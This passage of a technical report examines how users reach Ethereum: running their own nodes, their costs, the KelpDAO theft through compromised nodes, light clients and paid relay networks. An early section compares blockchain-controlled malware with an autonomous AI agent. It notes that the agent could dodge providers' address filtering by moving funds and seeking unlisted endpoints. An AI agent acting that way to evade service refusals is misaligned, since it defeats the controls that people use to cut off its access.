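Both groups could in principle have avoided outside services by running their own nodes. Kojusner and colleagues consider this unattractive because a full node needs a lot of computing resources, takes a long time to synchronise, and leaves hardware and network traces that investigators can follow. They did not see either group running one. Their view of what such groups would find practical is a judgement that Google did not test.

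The argument is convincing for nodes on victims' computers. A program that downloaded a blockchain onto a victim's laptop would fill the disk, and the owner would soon notice. The operators could instead run one node and direct every infected machine to it, but that node would be an ordinary server with a fixed address, which they moved to the blockchain to avoid.

The claim is less convincing when applied to what a well-funded group could do for itself. North Korea can afford a suitable machine, and a group that needed a node only for its own transactions would not have to reveal the node's address to thousands of victims. The groups also had little reason to run their own nodes while free endpoints and explorers answered their requests, so their choice does not show what they would have done if every provider had refused.

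### How an autonomous agent differs

An autonomous agent with its own server resembles this malware in that both run without a person approving each request and both can keep a list of alternative endpoints. But the malware needs very little from a provider. Each machine infected with EtherRAT sends each endpoint 288 requests a day, and the traffic comes from many victims' IP addresses. An agent that sends all its requests from one server would be more likely to exceed a free allowance and easier for a provider to recognise by its IP address.

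The agent may also need to send transactions for months, whereas the malware on victims' computers only reads from the blockchain. The people behind the malware do send transactions, and UNC5142's wallets updated their contracts from November 2024 to July 2025, so the group found nodes that accepted its transactions for eight months. Neither Google report identifies those nodes or mentions an attempt to make them refuse the transactions. People were also choosing the services and could try another if one failed, which an agent would have to do for itself.

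Filtering by blockchain address would probably work less well against an agent than against installed malware. Installed malware keeps looking up the contract or wallet address written into its code, and researchers can find that address by examining one copy. An agent can move its money to a new address and search for an endpoint not on its original list. A provider would have to identify the agent's address and then track it through each move.

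## What it takes to run a node

If every node provider refuses a user, that user can still reach Ethereum by running their own node. *Take full control. Run your own node*, an introduction on ethereum.org, lists among the benefits privacy and the ability to send transactions that a provider might refuse because of the user's account or IP address.

The introduction describes this as a guarantee that operators can pass a transaction to the rest of the network at any time. But the transaction also has to get into a block, and the builders who assemble blocks can leave it out, as most did with Tornado Cash transactions in late 2023. Ethereum's developers have planned a rule called FOCIL that would make it harder to leave transactions out. On 26 November 2026 they debated whether to scale it back and work on defences against quantum computers instead, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule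 Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They did not reach a decision.

### Installing and maintaining a node

*Spin up your own Ethereum node*, the technical guide on ethereum.org, lists five execution clients and five consensus clients. The operator chooses one of each and runs both on the same computer, where they authenticate each other with a shared secret file. The commands are only a few lines long, and launcher programs such as DappNode replace them with menus. Some vendors also sell preconfigured machines.

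Once the node has caught up with the chain, its owner can enter its address in MetaMask in place of Infura's. By default, the execution client accepts RPC requests only from the computer it runs on, so a phone cannot use it without further setup. The guide suggests connecting other devices through a VPN or a Tor address. It warns against opening the node directly to the internet, because strangers could overload it or steal funds from any wallet kept on it.

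The operator then has to monitor disk space, memory and the number of peers. A sudden shutdown can damage the database, and the node may then have to synchronise again from the beginning. After a week offline, a node has to process the week of blocks it missed before its answers are up to date.

Node operators have to update their software before each Ethereum upgrade takes effect. A node that still runs the old software after the rules change can no longer follow the chain everyone else is using, much as Infura's outdated components lost the main chain in 2020. The major upgrade Fusaka took effect in December 2025, and an operator who ignored it would have lost access that month. Developers have scheduled the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, for a test network on 15 December 2026, but as of 27 November they had not set a date for the main network.

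### The first synchronisation

A new node has no blocks or state. Its consensus client first downloads a checkpoint, a recent snapshot of the validators and their agreed chain, from a server on the internet. Ethereum on ARM's *Running Layer 1 nodes* puts this step at a few minutes. The consensus client then tells the execution client which block is the newest. It also downloads the new blocks, according to *Sync modes* in the go-ethereum (Geth) documentation.

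The execution client can build its copy of the state in two ways. Geth, Nethermind and Besu use snap sync, which downloads a recent copy of the state from peers and checks it against the block headers. Reth and Erigon download the old blocks and rerun their transactions, usually from the first block in 2015. Reth's *System Requirements* explains that this work runs mostly on one processor core, because a transaction may depend on the ones before it. Adding cores therefore does not speed it up much.

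The Ethereum on ARM project prepares Ethereum software for small, cheap single-board computers. It publishes approximate synchronisation times for two of them, the Raspberry Pi 5 and the Radxa Rock 5B. The table combines these times with disk sizes from ethereum.org's guide. Those sizes cover only the execution client, and the consensus client needs about 200 GB more.

| Execution client | Disk, full node | Disk, archive node | First synchronisation, full node on a small board |
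|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 500 GB+ | 12 TB+ | 12–18 hours |
| Nethermind | 500 GB+ | 12 TB+ | 12–18 hours |
| Besu | 800 GB+ | 12 TB+ | 18–24 hours |
| Reth | about 1.2 TB | 2.2 TB+ | 3–5 days |
| Erigon | about 2 TB | 2.5 TB+ | 4–6 days |

These times are rounded estimates, but the boards are slow, so a desktop computer with a good drive should do at least as well. Synchronising with Geth takes less than a day and normally happens once, although Google's analysts gave slow synchronisation as one reason malware groups would avoid running nodes. The wait matters more to someone whom a provider has just cut off without warning, who will need another endpoint until the new node is ready.

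A node that used snap sync has not run the old transactions itself, so it relies on the validators to have approved a correct state, though it then checks every new block in full. This reliance makes little practical difference to someone who wants to see a balance and make payments, because a false state could have entered the chain only if most validators had accepted it.

### Storage, memory and bandwidth

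In 2025 Wang and Van Cutsem wrote that an Ethereum node needs 2 TB of solid-state storage and a 25 Mbit/s connection. Those figures now match the official minimum, which Chaingateway's *Ethereum Node* reports from ethereum.org as of 5 November 2026: two processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 25 Mbit/s and 2 TB on an NVMe drive, a fast type of solid-state drive. An earlier version of the guide set the minimum at 8 GB of memory and 10 Mbit/s. Chaingateway sells an alternative to running a node, so it benefits if the requirements look high, but its figures are easy to check.

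The official pages have not always been consistent. The introduction for beginners calls a Raspberry Pi with as little as 4 to 8 GB of memory an excellent choice for personal use, though that much memory is well below the newer minimum.

Ethereum.org refers to EIP-7870, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, for its recommended hardware. For a full node, EIP-7870 recommends 4 TB of storage, 32 GB of memory, four processor cores, and a connection of 50 Mbit/s down and 15 Mbit/s up. It recommends 64 GB of memory for validators, because some combinations of clients use a lot of memory and have failed on machines with 16 GB. A full node with a very slow connection may fall a block or more behind, which is inconvenient but does not cost its owner a deposit.

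Developers intend to use these recommendations when they test software and decide how much work nodes must do. A weaker machine may therefore work today but fail after an upgrade. The recommended machine is meant to follow the chain for at least two to four years, according to *Hardware and Bandwidth Recommendations for Full Nodes and Validators*, a discussion on a developers' forum.

The type of drive matters as much as its size. Antoine (2026) explains in *Your NVMe Is Fast. Your Ethereum Node Doesn't Care* that a node may have to make 15 to 30 small reads from scattered places on the disk to look up one account. Manufacturers usually advertise the speed of long, continuous reads, which is a poor guide to how a drive handles this work. The 4 TB Crucial P3, for example, is advertised at 3,500 MB/s but manages only about 27,000 small random reads a second. Since March 2026, EIP-7870 has set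 a minimum of 50,000. Antoine describes a first synchronisation on a Crucial P3 that stalled for eight hours without any sign of a network or software fault.

The version before the March revision already described a drive capable of up to a million random operations a second, which few home computers would reach. Antoine writes that the revision added the first explicit speed requirements, but it probably made the official requirement easier to meet. It also made clear that many cheap drives fall short.

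Rented disks can have the same problem. In Antoine's comparison, a common type of Amazon cloud disk, set to 16,000 operations a second, took 615 microseconds on average to respond, about twice the 300-microsecond target that Geth users have reported. Amazon's faster disks cost much more, so the cheapest cloud server with enough space may still be too slow.

### Shrinking history and growing state

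A node needs the current state to check a new block, but not the blocks from years ago. Since July 2025, all execution clients have let operators delete the blocks from before the Merge, the September 2022 change in which validators replaced miners. According to *Partial history expiry announcement* (Garnett, 2025), this saves 300 to 500 GB, and a node then fits comfortably on a 2 TB disk. At the time, developers were still working on rolling expiry, under which nodes would keep deleting old blocks as the chain grew.

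Fewer nodes will then be able to supply old blocks to others. *Partial history expiry tweet thread*, a draft of the public announcement, advised developers who need old blocks to start getting them from outside history providers. The change makes an ordinary node cheaper to run but makes anyone who studies old transactions more dependent on those providers. It also affects new Reth and Erigon nodes that rerun every transaction, because they need the early blocks.

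The state keeps growing because every new account, token balance and contract adds to it. According to go-ethereum's *Hardware requirements* (2023), a Geth database grew by about 14 GB a week in September 2022 until its operator removed outdated data. At that rate, a node that starts today with 500 GB for Geth and 200 GB for the consensus client would fill a 2 TB disk in about 93 weeks (1,300 ÷ 14). Removing outdated data would make the disk last longer, but the database may be growing faster now.

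The hardware a node needs depends partly on Ethereum's gas limit. Ethereum measures the work a transaction causes in gas, and the limit caps the total for each block. Validators raised it in steps from 30 million to 60 million during 2025. A higher limit makes room for more transactions, but every node has to process them in the same twelve seconds and store any new state they create.

After the Glamsterdam upgrade, storage should grow less as transactions increase. One of the upgrade's changes, EIP-8037, sharply raises the gas cost of creating new state and counts that cost separately from other work. The Block reports that some developers had worried about its effect on existing smart contracts, but the execution client teams reached rough agreement to include it.

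According to Antoine, the target for state growth after the upgrade is 120 GiB a year. Four years at that rate would add 480 GiB, which a 4 TB disk could easily hold. Glamsterdam will also let a node identify in advance which parts of the state a block uses, so it can fetch them all at once. Antoine does not expect this to make slower drives adequate, because the reads will arrive in bursts. The forum discussion also gives 4 TB as the expected disk recommendation after further history expiry, given the plans to increase Ethereum's capacity.

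### When an archive node is necessary

A full node is enough to check current balances, send payments and see whether they arrived. An accountant who wants the balance of an address on the last day of 2021 needs an archive node, or access to someone else's.

The cost of running an archive node depends mainly on the software. Geth, Nethermind and Besu need at least 12 TB of disk space, while Reth and Erigon store old states more compactly. Ethereum.org lists 2.2 TB for a Reth archive node, which is probably too low, because Reth's documentation gave 2.8 TB in June 2025. Adding 200 GB for the consensus client brings the total to 3 TB, which fits on the 4 TB drive that EIP-7870 recommends for an ordinary full node. The same archive on Geth would take four such drives.

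Geth can also keep every state from the day the node first synchronises onward, without the earlier ones. A business that only needs records of its own future activity could run a node this way and avoid most of the storage.

### A monthly budget

*On Hardware Requirements For Validators* estimated in early 2025 that the parts for an eight-core validator machine cost about $1,000, including $300–400 for the processor and $300 for a 4 TB drive. A full node does not need a machine this powerful.

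A $1,000 computer that lasts two to four years costs between $21 and $42 a month. If it draws 40 watts day and night and power costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $6 a month (0.04 kW × 730 hours × $0.20). A household that already has an unmetered internet connection pays nothing extra for bandwidth. The total is then $27 to $48 a month, or $48 to $89 if the parts now cost twice as much. These figures exclude the operator's time.

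An October 2026 comparison of provider plans in the Cyprus Mail gives prices in the same range. For $49 a month, Dwellir offers 25 million requests, Chainstack 20 million ordinary requests and Quicknode about 4 million. The article favours Chainstack so consistently that it reads like an advertisement, although its prices come from the companies' own pages.

Many users would not have to pay a provider. An application that sends one request per second makes about 2.6 million a month, and Chainstack's free plan allows 3 million. For such a user, running a node costs more than using a provider, and the reason to run one is independence or privacy.

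However, some companies have made their free plans less generous. Wang and Van Cutsem listed Alchemy's free monthly allowance as 300 million "compute units", while the later figure in the Cyprus Mail's article was 30 million. A typical contract read uses 26 units, so the smaller allowance covers about 1.15 million reads. Quicknode also had a free monthly allowance in Wang and Van Cutsem's list, but it now offers only a one-month trial.

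For heavy use, a home node would be far cheaper than a provider if it could keep up with the requests. A trading program that sends 100 requests a second makes about 259 million a month. That would cost about $1,220 at Dwellir, which charges $5 for each extra million requests on its $49 plan.

A rented server would have to cost less than $48 a month to compete with the home computer in the first calculation. It probably costs more, because the operator also pays for several terabytes of fast storage, which ethereum.org's guide warns can make renting expensive. Providers also rent out private nodes that they manage themselves, at higher prices. Chainstack offers them only on its $199 plan and above, and Dwellir's private Ethereum clusters start at $12,600 a month.

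### Solana and Base

Ethereum's developers have tried to keep nodes light enough to run on a home computer. Solana, a separate blockchain designed for speed, produces more than one block a second. To keep up, node operators normally use data-centre servers with at least 256 GB of memory and a gigabit connection. Few people could run a Solana node at home, so a user who leaves or is cut off by a node provider will usually have to find another provider or rent a server.

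Base is one of Ethereum's layer-2 networks. In June 2025, the listed requirements for Reth node software were at least 128 GB of memory for a Base node, compared with 8 GB for an Ethereum full node. A full Base node needed 2 TB of disk and an archive node 4.1 TB. A Base node also has to read data from Ethereum, so its operator needs to either run an Ethereum node, which would take another 1.2 TB, or use a provider's endpoint.

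Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched Base with itself as the only sequencer, the operator that receives transactions and decides their order. Someone running a Base node can check balances independently, but new transactions normally still go through Coinbase. If Coinbase refuses one, the user can submit it through a contract on Ethereum, which takes longer and requires paying Ethereum's fees. On Ethereum, validators take turns ordering transactions, so no single company holds that role.

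### What a self-run node still depends on

A rented node depends on the hosting company, which can stop the server, usually knows who pays for it and may have to comply with court orders. In November 2022 Hetzner, one of the largest hosts of Ethereum nodes, shut off servers running Solana nodes because its terms did not allow them. An operator who loses a server can move to another host, but has to synchronise the node again unless they have kept a copy of the data. Operators who own their machine avoid the risk of a hosting company shutting it off.

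A home node still needs an internet provider, which knows the subscriber's name and address and can end the contract. The provider can probably also tell from the steady traffic with many peers that a customer is running a node. Some contracts limit monthly data, and the guide on ethereum.org warns that a node may exceed the limit.

Running a node can also make its operator easier to find, because a node reveals its IP address to every peer it connects to, while a user of Infura reveals theirs to Infura. Researchers have collected thousands of nodes' IP addresses to map where the nodes are. An investigator can use an IP address to ask the internet provider or hosting company for the customer's name. The IP address alone does not reveal the operator's wallet, but someone connected to most of the network may be able to work out which node sent a transaction first.

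A VPN can hide the node's home IP address from peers, but the VPN company then becomes another intermediary. Tor is harder to use because Ethereum nodes find one another through UDP, a protocol that Tor does not carry. The Tor address in ethereum.org's guide is for the owner's requests to the node and does not hide the node's connections to its peers.

Software downloads are a much weaker point of control. Most client teams publish their programs on GitHub, which removed Tornado Cash's account in 2022 and could remove theirs. But anyone can host a copy of an open-source program, and operators can check its signature to confirm that the developers released it. A client team cannot stop operators from using a version they already have. If it stopped releasing new ones, they could switch to another client.

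A new node also needs to find its first peers. It usually contacts a few nodes whose addresses the developers have built into the software, and those nodes send it the addresses of others. Their operators could ignore requests from a particular IP address, but the new node's operator can enter the address of any other willing node by hand. Once the node has enough peers, it no longer needs the original ones.

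The checkpoint is harder to replace with a technical check. Validators who withdrew their deposits long ago could use their old keys to sign a false version of the chain's history without risking any money. A node that has just joined cannot tell from the signatures alone which version came first, so it has to start from a recent block that its operator has reason to trust.

Whoever runs a checkpoint server can see the IP address of each new node that connects and can refuse to serve it. If one server does not work, Ethereum on ARM recommends trying another. A malicious server could also supply a checkpoint from a false chain. The node operator can guard against this by comparing the block's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one shown by several independent block explorers or by a friend's node. This check takes a few minutes and is needed only when setting up the node or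 after it has been offline for a long time.

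## Designs for checking or replacing a provider

On 18 April 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $292 million by feeding a company false answers about a blockchain through two nodes that the company ran itself. People who run their own node don't have to trust a provider, but they must keep intruders out of the node. Developers have therefore looked for ways to check an answer no matter who supplies it, and to buy answers from many operators instead of one.

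### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that earns validator rewards. Holders can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge, which locks it on one blockchain and releases the same amount on another. Blockchains cannot read each other's records, so an outside verifier has to confirm that the tokens were locked. Kelp's bridge used LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains, and released tokens once a single verifier had signed. LayerZero's company, LayerZero Labs, ran that verifier.

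LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to 6 March, when the attackers tricked one of the company's developers into copying a malicious code repository. The malware stole the developer's session keys, which gave access to the cloud servers where LayerZero ran its nodes. By 18 April the attackers had injected a program into the memory of two nodes in separate regions. The program read each node's traffic and could alter the replies. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), the nodes sent false replies only to the verifier and accurate ones to every other IP address, including those of LayerZero's own monitoring tools.

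The verifier also consulted healthy nodes at outside providers. The attackers flooded those nodes with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier switched to the two compromised nodes. LayerZero's two accounts give different start times for the flood (16:30 and 17:20 UTC), both before the theft at 17:35. The verifier then confirmed a deposit on Unichain, a layer-2 network, that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum.

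OpenZeppelin points out that every smart contract involved worked as designed. LayerZero's investigators found no sign that anyone had stolen the verifier's signing keys. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reported Kelp's claim that the verifier signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, which failed only because Kelp had paused its contracts.

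LayerZero blamed Kelp for requiring only one verifier. Kelp replied that LayerZero's staff had approved this default setting. In May, LayerZero conceded that it should not have been the sole verifier for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026).

LayerZero had described the two nodes as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. But one developer's credentials gave access to both, so they were effectively a single source in this attack. LayerZero's monitoring tools missed the fraud because they requested data from their own IP addresses and received correct replies. They could have caught it only by inspecting the replies that the verifier received.

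OpenZeppelin passes on advice from SEAL 911, an emergency security group, to compare answers from several independent sources and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. The group also recommends using local nodes for sensitive operations, but that would not have been enough in this case.

LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement among several sources with different operators, hosting companies and regions. This helps only if the verifier stops when too few sources respond. If it needs three matching answers out of four, an attacker who controls two sources and disables the other two can halt transfers but cannot forge one. In April the verifier carried on with the sources it had left, so disabling some sources allowed false data to be accepted.

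### How a light client checks a block

Comparing sources works only if enough of them are honest. A light client can instead test a single answer by checking that a block header belongs to the real chain and that the answer matches that header.

To let a client check the header, Ethereum randomly selects 512 validators about every 27 hours to form a sync committee, according to *Light clients*, a page on ethereum.org. The members sign each new header, and software combines their signatures into one and lists who signed. The client accepts the header if at least 342 members, more than two thirds of the committee, signed it. Checking the combined signature takes one operation instead of hundreds.

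Because Ethereum picks the members at random, an attacker cannot easily fill a committee with their own validators. Someone who controlled half of all validators would hold about 256 seats on average. Getting 342 would take a draw more than seven standard deviations above that, which would practically never happen. But the client still has to assume that nobody has bribed or hacked enough of the chosen members, whose public keys are known before their term begins. A full node avoids this assumption for new blocks because it runs every transaction itself.

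The client also has to know who is on the committee. Like a new full node, it starts from a checkpoint. As a16z crypto's *Building Helios* describes the process, the checkpoint block identifies the current committee and the next one. The client uses the next committee's signatures to verify a block from the following period, and that block identifies the committee after that. Each step covers 27 hours, so a client with a 30-day-old checkpoint needs about 27 steps to catch up.

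### A small Merkle proof

Every header contains a state root, a short fingerprint computed from the balances and other data of all accounts. A Merkle proof is a list of numbers that connects one account to that root.

Imagine a blockchain with four accounts. Ana has 2 ether, Ben 7, Cleo 1 and Dev 4. To combine two numbers *x* and *y* into a fingerprint, compute 127*x* + 311*y* and keep the last three digits:

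- Ana and Ben: 127 × 2 + 311 × 7 = 2,431, which gives 431.
- Cleo and Dev: 127 × 1 + 311 × 4 = 1,371, which gives 371.
- Root: 127 × 431 + 311 × 371 = 170,118, which gives 118.

Ana's light client has a header signed by the committee, with the root 118. It requests her balance from a provider, which returns 2 along with two companion numbers, Ben's 7 and the other pair's 371. The client computes 431 from the 2 and the 7, then 118 from the 431 and the 371. This result matches the root in the header, so the client accepts the balance without receiving Cleo's or Dev's.

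If the provider claims that Ana has 9 ether, the same calculation gives 320 and then 21, and the client rejects the answer.

A provider can easily cheat this toy formula by sending 98 in place of 371, which makes the false balance of 9 also produce 118. Ethereum uses a hash function with 256-bit results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute for it. Ethereum's proofs also look different because its tree branches up to 16 ways at each level, but the principle is the same. Proofs stay short as the number of accounts grows. With a million accounts paired off as in the example, the client would need only 20 companion numbers.

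### What a proof cannot do

Ana can use the number 118 to detect a false balance, but she cannot calculate the true balance from it. If the provider sends nothing, her client has nothing to check. As a16z crypto acknowledges, a provider can still deny access to data even though it can no longer falsify the data.

A provider could also withhold new headers and answer from an old block, with a valid proof for that block. A client can usually detect from its clock that it is behind, but it needs another source to catch up.

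*Light clients* suggests building this kind of check into bridges. Requiring proof of the deposit would have made the KelpDAO theft much harder, because the compromised nodes could not have linked an invented deposit to a genuine header. However, the verifier would also have needed a trustworthy source for Unichain's headers, which Ethereum's sync committee does not sign.

### Helios

Helios is a light client from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It runs on the user's device, synchronises in about two seconds and stores almost nothing. It gets headers and committee signatures from one outside source, and balances and proofs from an ordinary node provider. Neither source has to be honest, but Helios stops working if either one refuses to respond and the user has no replacement.

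A wallet can use Helios as if it were a node. a16z crypto's *Helios* explains that the program opens an endpoint on the user's computer, so a MetaMask user could enter the endpoint's address in place of Infura's. Helios then forwards each request to the provider and passes on the answer only after verifying it. It can also check results from smart contracts, such as a price from a token exchange.

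The main example in *Building Helios* is a provider that reports a false price. Suppose a user wants to sell 1 ether when the true price is 3,000 USDC, but the provider reports 2,700. The wallet allows for a 1% price change, so it has the user sign a trade that accepts 2,673 USDC or more. The provider can hide the transaction from other traders and place its own trades around it, so that the user receives the minimum and the provider keeps up to 327 USDC. When a16z crypto published the article, it said that no provider had done this.

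With Helios, a light client, the wallet gets the true price even if the provider reports a false one, and sets the minimum at 2,970 USDC. The provider can still hold back the transaction and place its own trades around it, but it can take at most 30 USDC.

Helios also depends on a trusted first checkpoint. The code includes one chosen by a16z crypto, which new users trust unless they enter another. The program then saves newer checkpoints as it runs. In the worst-case analysis, a checkpoint is safe for about two weeks, though a16z crypto cites more practical estimates of many months.

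### How far wallets have adopted it

The evidence for 2026 is mostly plans and early releases. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum may finally kill “trust me” wallets in 2026* classes Helios as live and usable. However, *Light clients*, last updated on 25 February 2026, lists Helios with three other projects and says that, as far as its editors know, none of the four is considered ready for production.

The most prominent effort to put verification into wallets is Kohaku, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the protocol. Kohaku is producing a toolkit for wallet developers and a reference wallet, and CryptoSlate reports that the first phase will include Helios. The reference wallet, a modified version of the Ambire wallet, is meant for experienced users. *Executing the Trustless Manifesto*, an EthCC talk from April 2026, described how Kohaku had also integrated Colibri, another client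 that verifies a provider's data on the user's device.

Kohaku has since released software, but the tools described in The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation's Kohaku Initiative Launches SDK for Wallet-Level Privacy Integration* are for private payments, and the main one is an early test release (version 0.0.1-alpha.21). None of this shows that a wallet with millions of users checks balances by default. MetaMask still uses an ordinary connection to Infura by default.

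Developers can verify balances in their own programs without waiting for wallets to do it. Nethereum's *Consensus Light Client* documents a programming library that intercepts a program's balance requests and checks the replies against a verified state root. The developer adds one line to the code that connects to the provider and changes nothing else.

### PARP, a way to pay strangers for honest answers

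A light client can detect false answers, but it gives node operators no reason to answer. Wang and Van Cutsem designed PARP, the Permissionless Accountable RPC Protocol, to add payments and penalties so that a client can buy service from a node without knowing anything about its operator.

The node's operator first deposits tokens in a smart contract, which also serves as a public directory of available nodes. A client picks a node and contacts it. If the node accepts, it returns a signed confirmation with an expiry time. The client then opens a payment channel by sending a transaction that locks up a budget for this node, say 1,000 units. The two can then exchange any number of payments without putting each one on the blockchain.

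Each request has seven parts:

req = (α, h_B, a, γ, h_req, σ_a, σ_req)

Here α identifies the channel, h_B is the hash of the newest block the client knows, a is the total the client owes so far, and γ is the RPC call. The hash h_req covers these four items. The client signs the channel and the total to produce σ_a, and signs the whole request to produce σ_req. If each request costs 1 unit, the client's third request contains a signed promise to pay 3 units in total. The node can discard the earlier promises and later collect everything with this one. Because σ_a is separate, the node can claim its money without publishing what the client asked.

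The node signs its whole reply, which contains the answer, a Merkle proof, the number of the block it used, and copies of the payment total and the request's hash and signature. The client treats the reply as fraud if the payment total has changed, if the block is older than the one in the request, or if the proof fails. It can then send the signed request and reply to a smart contract through a second node, since the first is unlikely to forward evidence against itself. The contract repeats the checks. If it confirms the fraud, it takes the first node's deposit and divides it among the client, the second node and the other nodes in the network.

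Either party can finish by submitting the latest signed total. The other then has a fixed period to submit a higher one, and each valid submission restarts that period. This protects the node from a client who presents an old promise of 3 units after using 300. The node cannot inflate the bill because it cannot forge the client's signature.

### PARP's overhead

Wang and Van Cutsem built a prototype of PARP on Geth and tested it on a private network of three nodes. PARP added 226 bytes to each request, nearly tripling the size of a 118-byte balance request. It added 187 bytes plus a proof to each reply. The proof averaged about 1,150 bytes for a transaction in a block of 200 transactions.

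For requests that submit a transaction, the extra work on both sides took about 23 milliseconds. That is small compared with Infura's median response time from Miami, which Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro give as 0.77 seconds. The result for balance requests is harder to interpret. The paper lists 5.78 milliseconds for checking the proof but only 1.01 milliseconds for the whole step that includes it, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

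When 20 clients each sent two requests a second, the node used 14.3% of its processor capacity, 3.4 times as much as an ordinary Geth node. Wang and Van Cutsem consider this acceptable. But the test lasted two minutes on a small private chain, and a node on the main network would also have to process a full block every twelve seconds.

Blockchain fees are the larger obstacle for small users. Opening a channel, closing it and confirming the closure cost $18.89 on Ethereum, assuming an ether price of $4,000 and a gas price of 12 gwei (billionths of an ether). A client that opened channels with three nodes, for backup, would pay nearly $57 in fees on top of the price of the answers. On Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, the same three steps cost 16 cents per channel.

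### PARP's assumptions and gaps

PARP assumes that the client can get free block headers from any full node and that messages between honest parties arrive within a known time. The contract that checks evidence of fraud can look up only the last 256 block hashes, so the client has about 51 minutes to submit that evidence, and a phone that loses its connection for an hour may miss the deadline.

The penalty has a bigger gap, because the client rejects a reply that lacks a valid signature but cannot prove who sent it. A careful dishonest operator would therefore leave false answers unsigned, losing the customer but keeping the deposit. The client is still safe, because it never acts on an answer that fails the checks. The Merkle proof provides most of the client's protection, while the deposit mainly deters operators from making mistakes or tampering openly.

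PARP also does not penalize a node that stops replying. The client signs its payment before it receives an answer, so the node can keep the last payment, which covers only one request. A node can also refuse a client at the start, when it would normally confirm the channel. PARP removes registration and makes it easy to look for another node, but it cannot force any particular node to serve a client.

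Wang and Van Cutsem acknowledge that in their design the node still sees the client's IP address and the contents of each request. A client can use a fresh blockchain address for the channel, but it has to put money there first, and that payment may reveal a link to its other accounts. Wang and Van Cutsem also leave open how large the deposit should be and how much a request should cost, so it is hard to say whether operators would find the business worthwhile.

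### Pocket Network and relay mining

Pocket Network has tried paying many operators to answer requests, on a much larger scale than the PARP prototype. Operators deposit Pocket's own token to offer service, and applications deposit it to use that service. An application's deposit limits how many requests it can make. In each session, which lasts a fixed number of blocks, the network assigns each application a random group of operators (twelve in Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro's example). If one operator fails, the application can use the others.

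To pay operators fairly, the network has to measure how many requests each one served. Recording every request on a blockchain would be far too expensive, and Pocket's original method of proving that operators had done the work already took up 70% of its block space. Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro proposed relay mining, which estimates the number of requests from a random sample.

The application signs its request and the operator signs the reply. The operator then hashes the signed pair and keeps it as a claim only if the hash meets a condition that a known fraction *p* of pairs will meet by chance. If the operators end up with *C* claims, the network estimates the total number of requests as

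R = C ÷ p

If *p* is one in 100,000, for example, 10,000 claims give an estimate of a billion requests. A count of 10,000 typically varies by chance by about 100, its square root, so the estimate should usually be within a percent or two. The network adjusts *p* as traffic changes to keep the number of claims near a target.

To prevent operators from inventing claims, the design requires each operator to first publish a fingerprint of its whole collection of claims. A few blocks later, the network picks a random point in the collection, and the operator must reveal the claim nearest to it. Nobody knows the point in advance, so an operator with many invalid claims will probably have to reveal one.

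This proves how many signed replies the operator produced, but not that they were true. A false balance earns the same reward as a correct one, and the paper leaves checking service quality to other work. To guard against false answers, an application that uses Pocket still needs to run a light client or compare replies from different operators.

### Who controls the gateway

Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro call Pocket permissionless. Wang and Van Cutsem partly disagree, reporting that its operators have to pass identity checks and that users reach the network through gateways that control access. Wang and Van Cutsem were promoting a rival design, and Pocket may have changed its rules since. But if they are right, a gateway can turn away a customer even when all twelve operators would have answered. Ankr has a similar weakness, because it distributes requests among operators through its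 own load balancer.

Lava is another network of this kind. In 2023 Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro described it as still in development, with plans to limit each customer's use by computing work instead of by number of requests. It now competes with Infura and Alchemy. Spreading requests among many operators should help Lava's customers when one operator fails. It protects them from being refused service only if their software can contact the operators directly, without going through a gateway that one company runs.

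Infura keeps the most control in its failover scheme, the Decentralized Infrastructure Network (DIN). Customers connect with an Infura API key, so Infura can refuse a request before it reaches any partner company. A customer could sign up with a partner separately, but would then depend on that company's decision rather than on the DIN.

| Design | Refusal | Failure | Misreporting | Observation |
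|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several endpoints | Helps if enough others respond | Helps if enough others respond | Exposes it if the sources are independent | Worse, because more companies see each request |
| Light client such as Helios | No help alone | No help alone | Exposes it wherever a proof is available | No help |
| PARP | Easier to switch, but nodes can decline | Easier to switch, at a cost per channel | Exposes it and can penalise signed false answers | No registration, but the node sees requests and IP address |
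| Pocket | Depends on the gateway | Several operators per session | Relay mining does not check it | Gateway and operators can see requests |
| Lava | Depends on the gateway | Other operators can take over | Needs a separate check | Needs a separate defence |
| DIN | No help if Infura refuses | Partners can take over | Needs a separate check | Infura and the partner can see forwarded requests |

Having many operators does not guarantee better reliability. Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro roughly estimated in 2023 that Pocket was available 99% of the time and Infura 99.99%, which means about seven hours of downtime a month for Pocket and about four minutes for Infura. Response times were nearly the same.

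According to people with ties to Pocket, its traffic peaked at 2 billion requests a day in May 2023. That is a little under a third of the estimate for Infura that year. The figure shows that a market of many operators can carry heavy traffic, but not how much Pocket carries now, or how much Lava and the DIN carry.

### Using endpoints that nobody vouches for

A light client cannot by itself stop a provider from refusing requests, but it makes more endpoints safe to use. A user who has lost access to Infura can try any endpoint that supplies proofs, even one run by an anonymous operator, because the client would detect a false balance.

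EtherRAT accepts the answer that most endpoints give, so it can be misled if most of them return the same false answer. A program that checks proofs can get the right balance from a single honest endpoint that responds, even if all the others lie or refuse, as long as it also has a genuine recent block header.

No proof can show that an endpoint has passed on a transaction, so the program can only watch for it in later blocks and verify its inclusion once it appears. If it doesn't appear within a few minutes, the program can send the same signed transaction through another endpoint without risking a double payment.

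*Light clients* mentions the Portal Network as a possible replacement for companies' endpoints. In this network, many small computers would each store part of the blockchain's data and supply it to light clients. Wang and Van Cutsem object that participants are unpaid volunteers. But each volunteer would store and serve only a small part of the data, a much lighter burden than opening a full node to the public.

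### Hiding the request

All these designs still reveal to somebody which account the user is asking about. Trying more endpoints makes this worse because each one receives the address.
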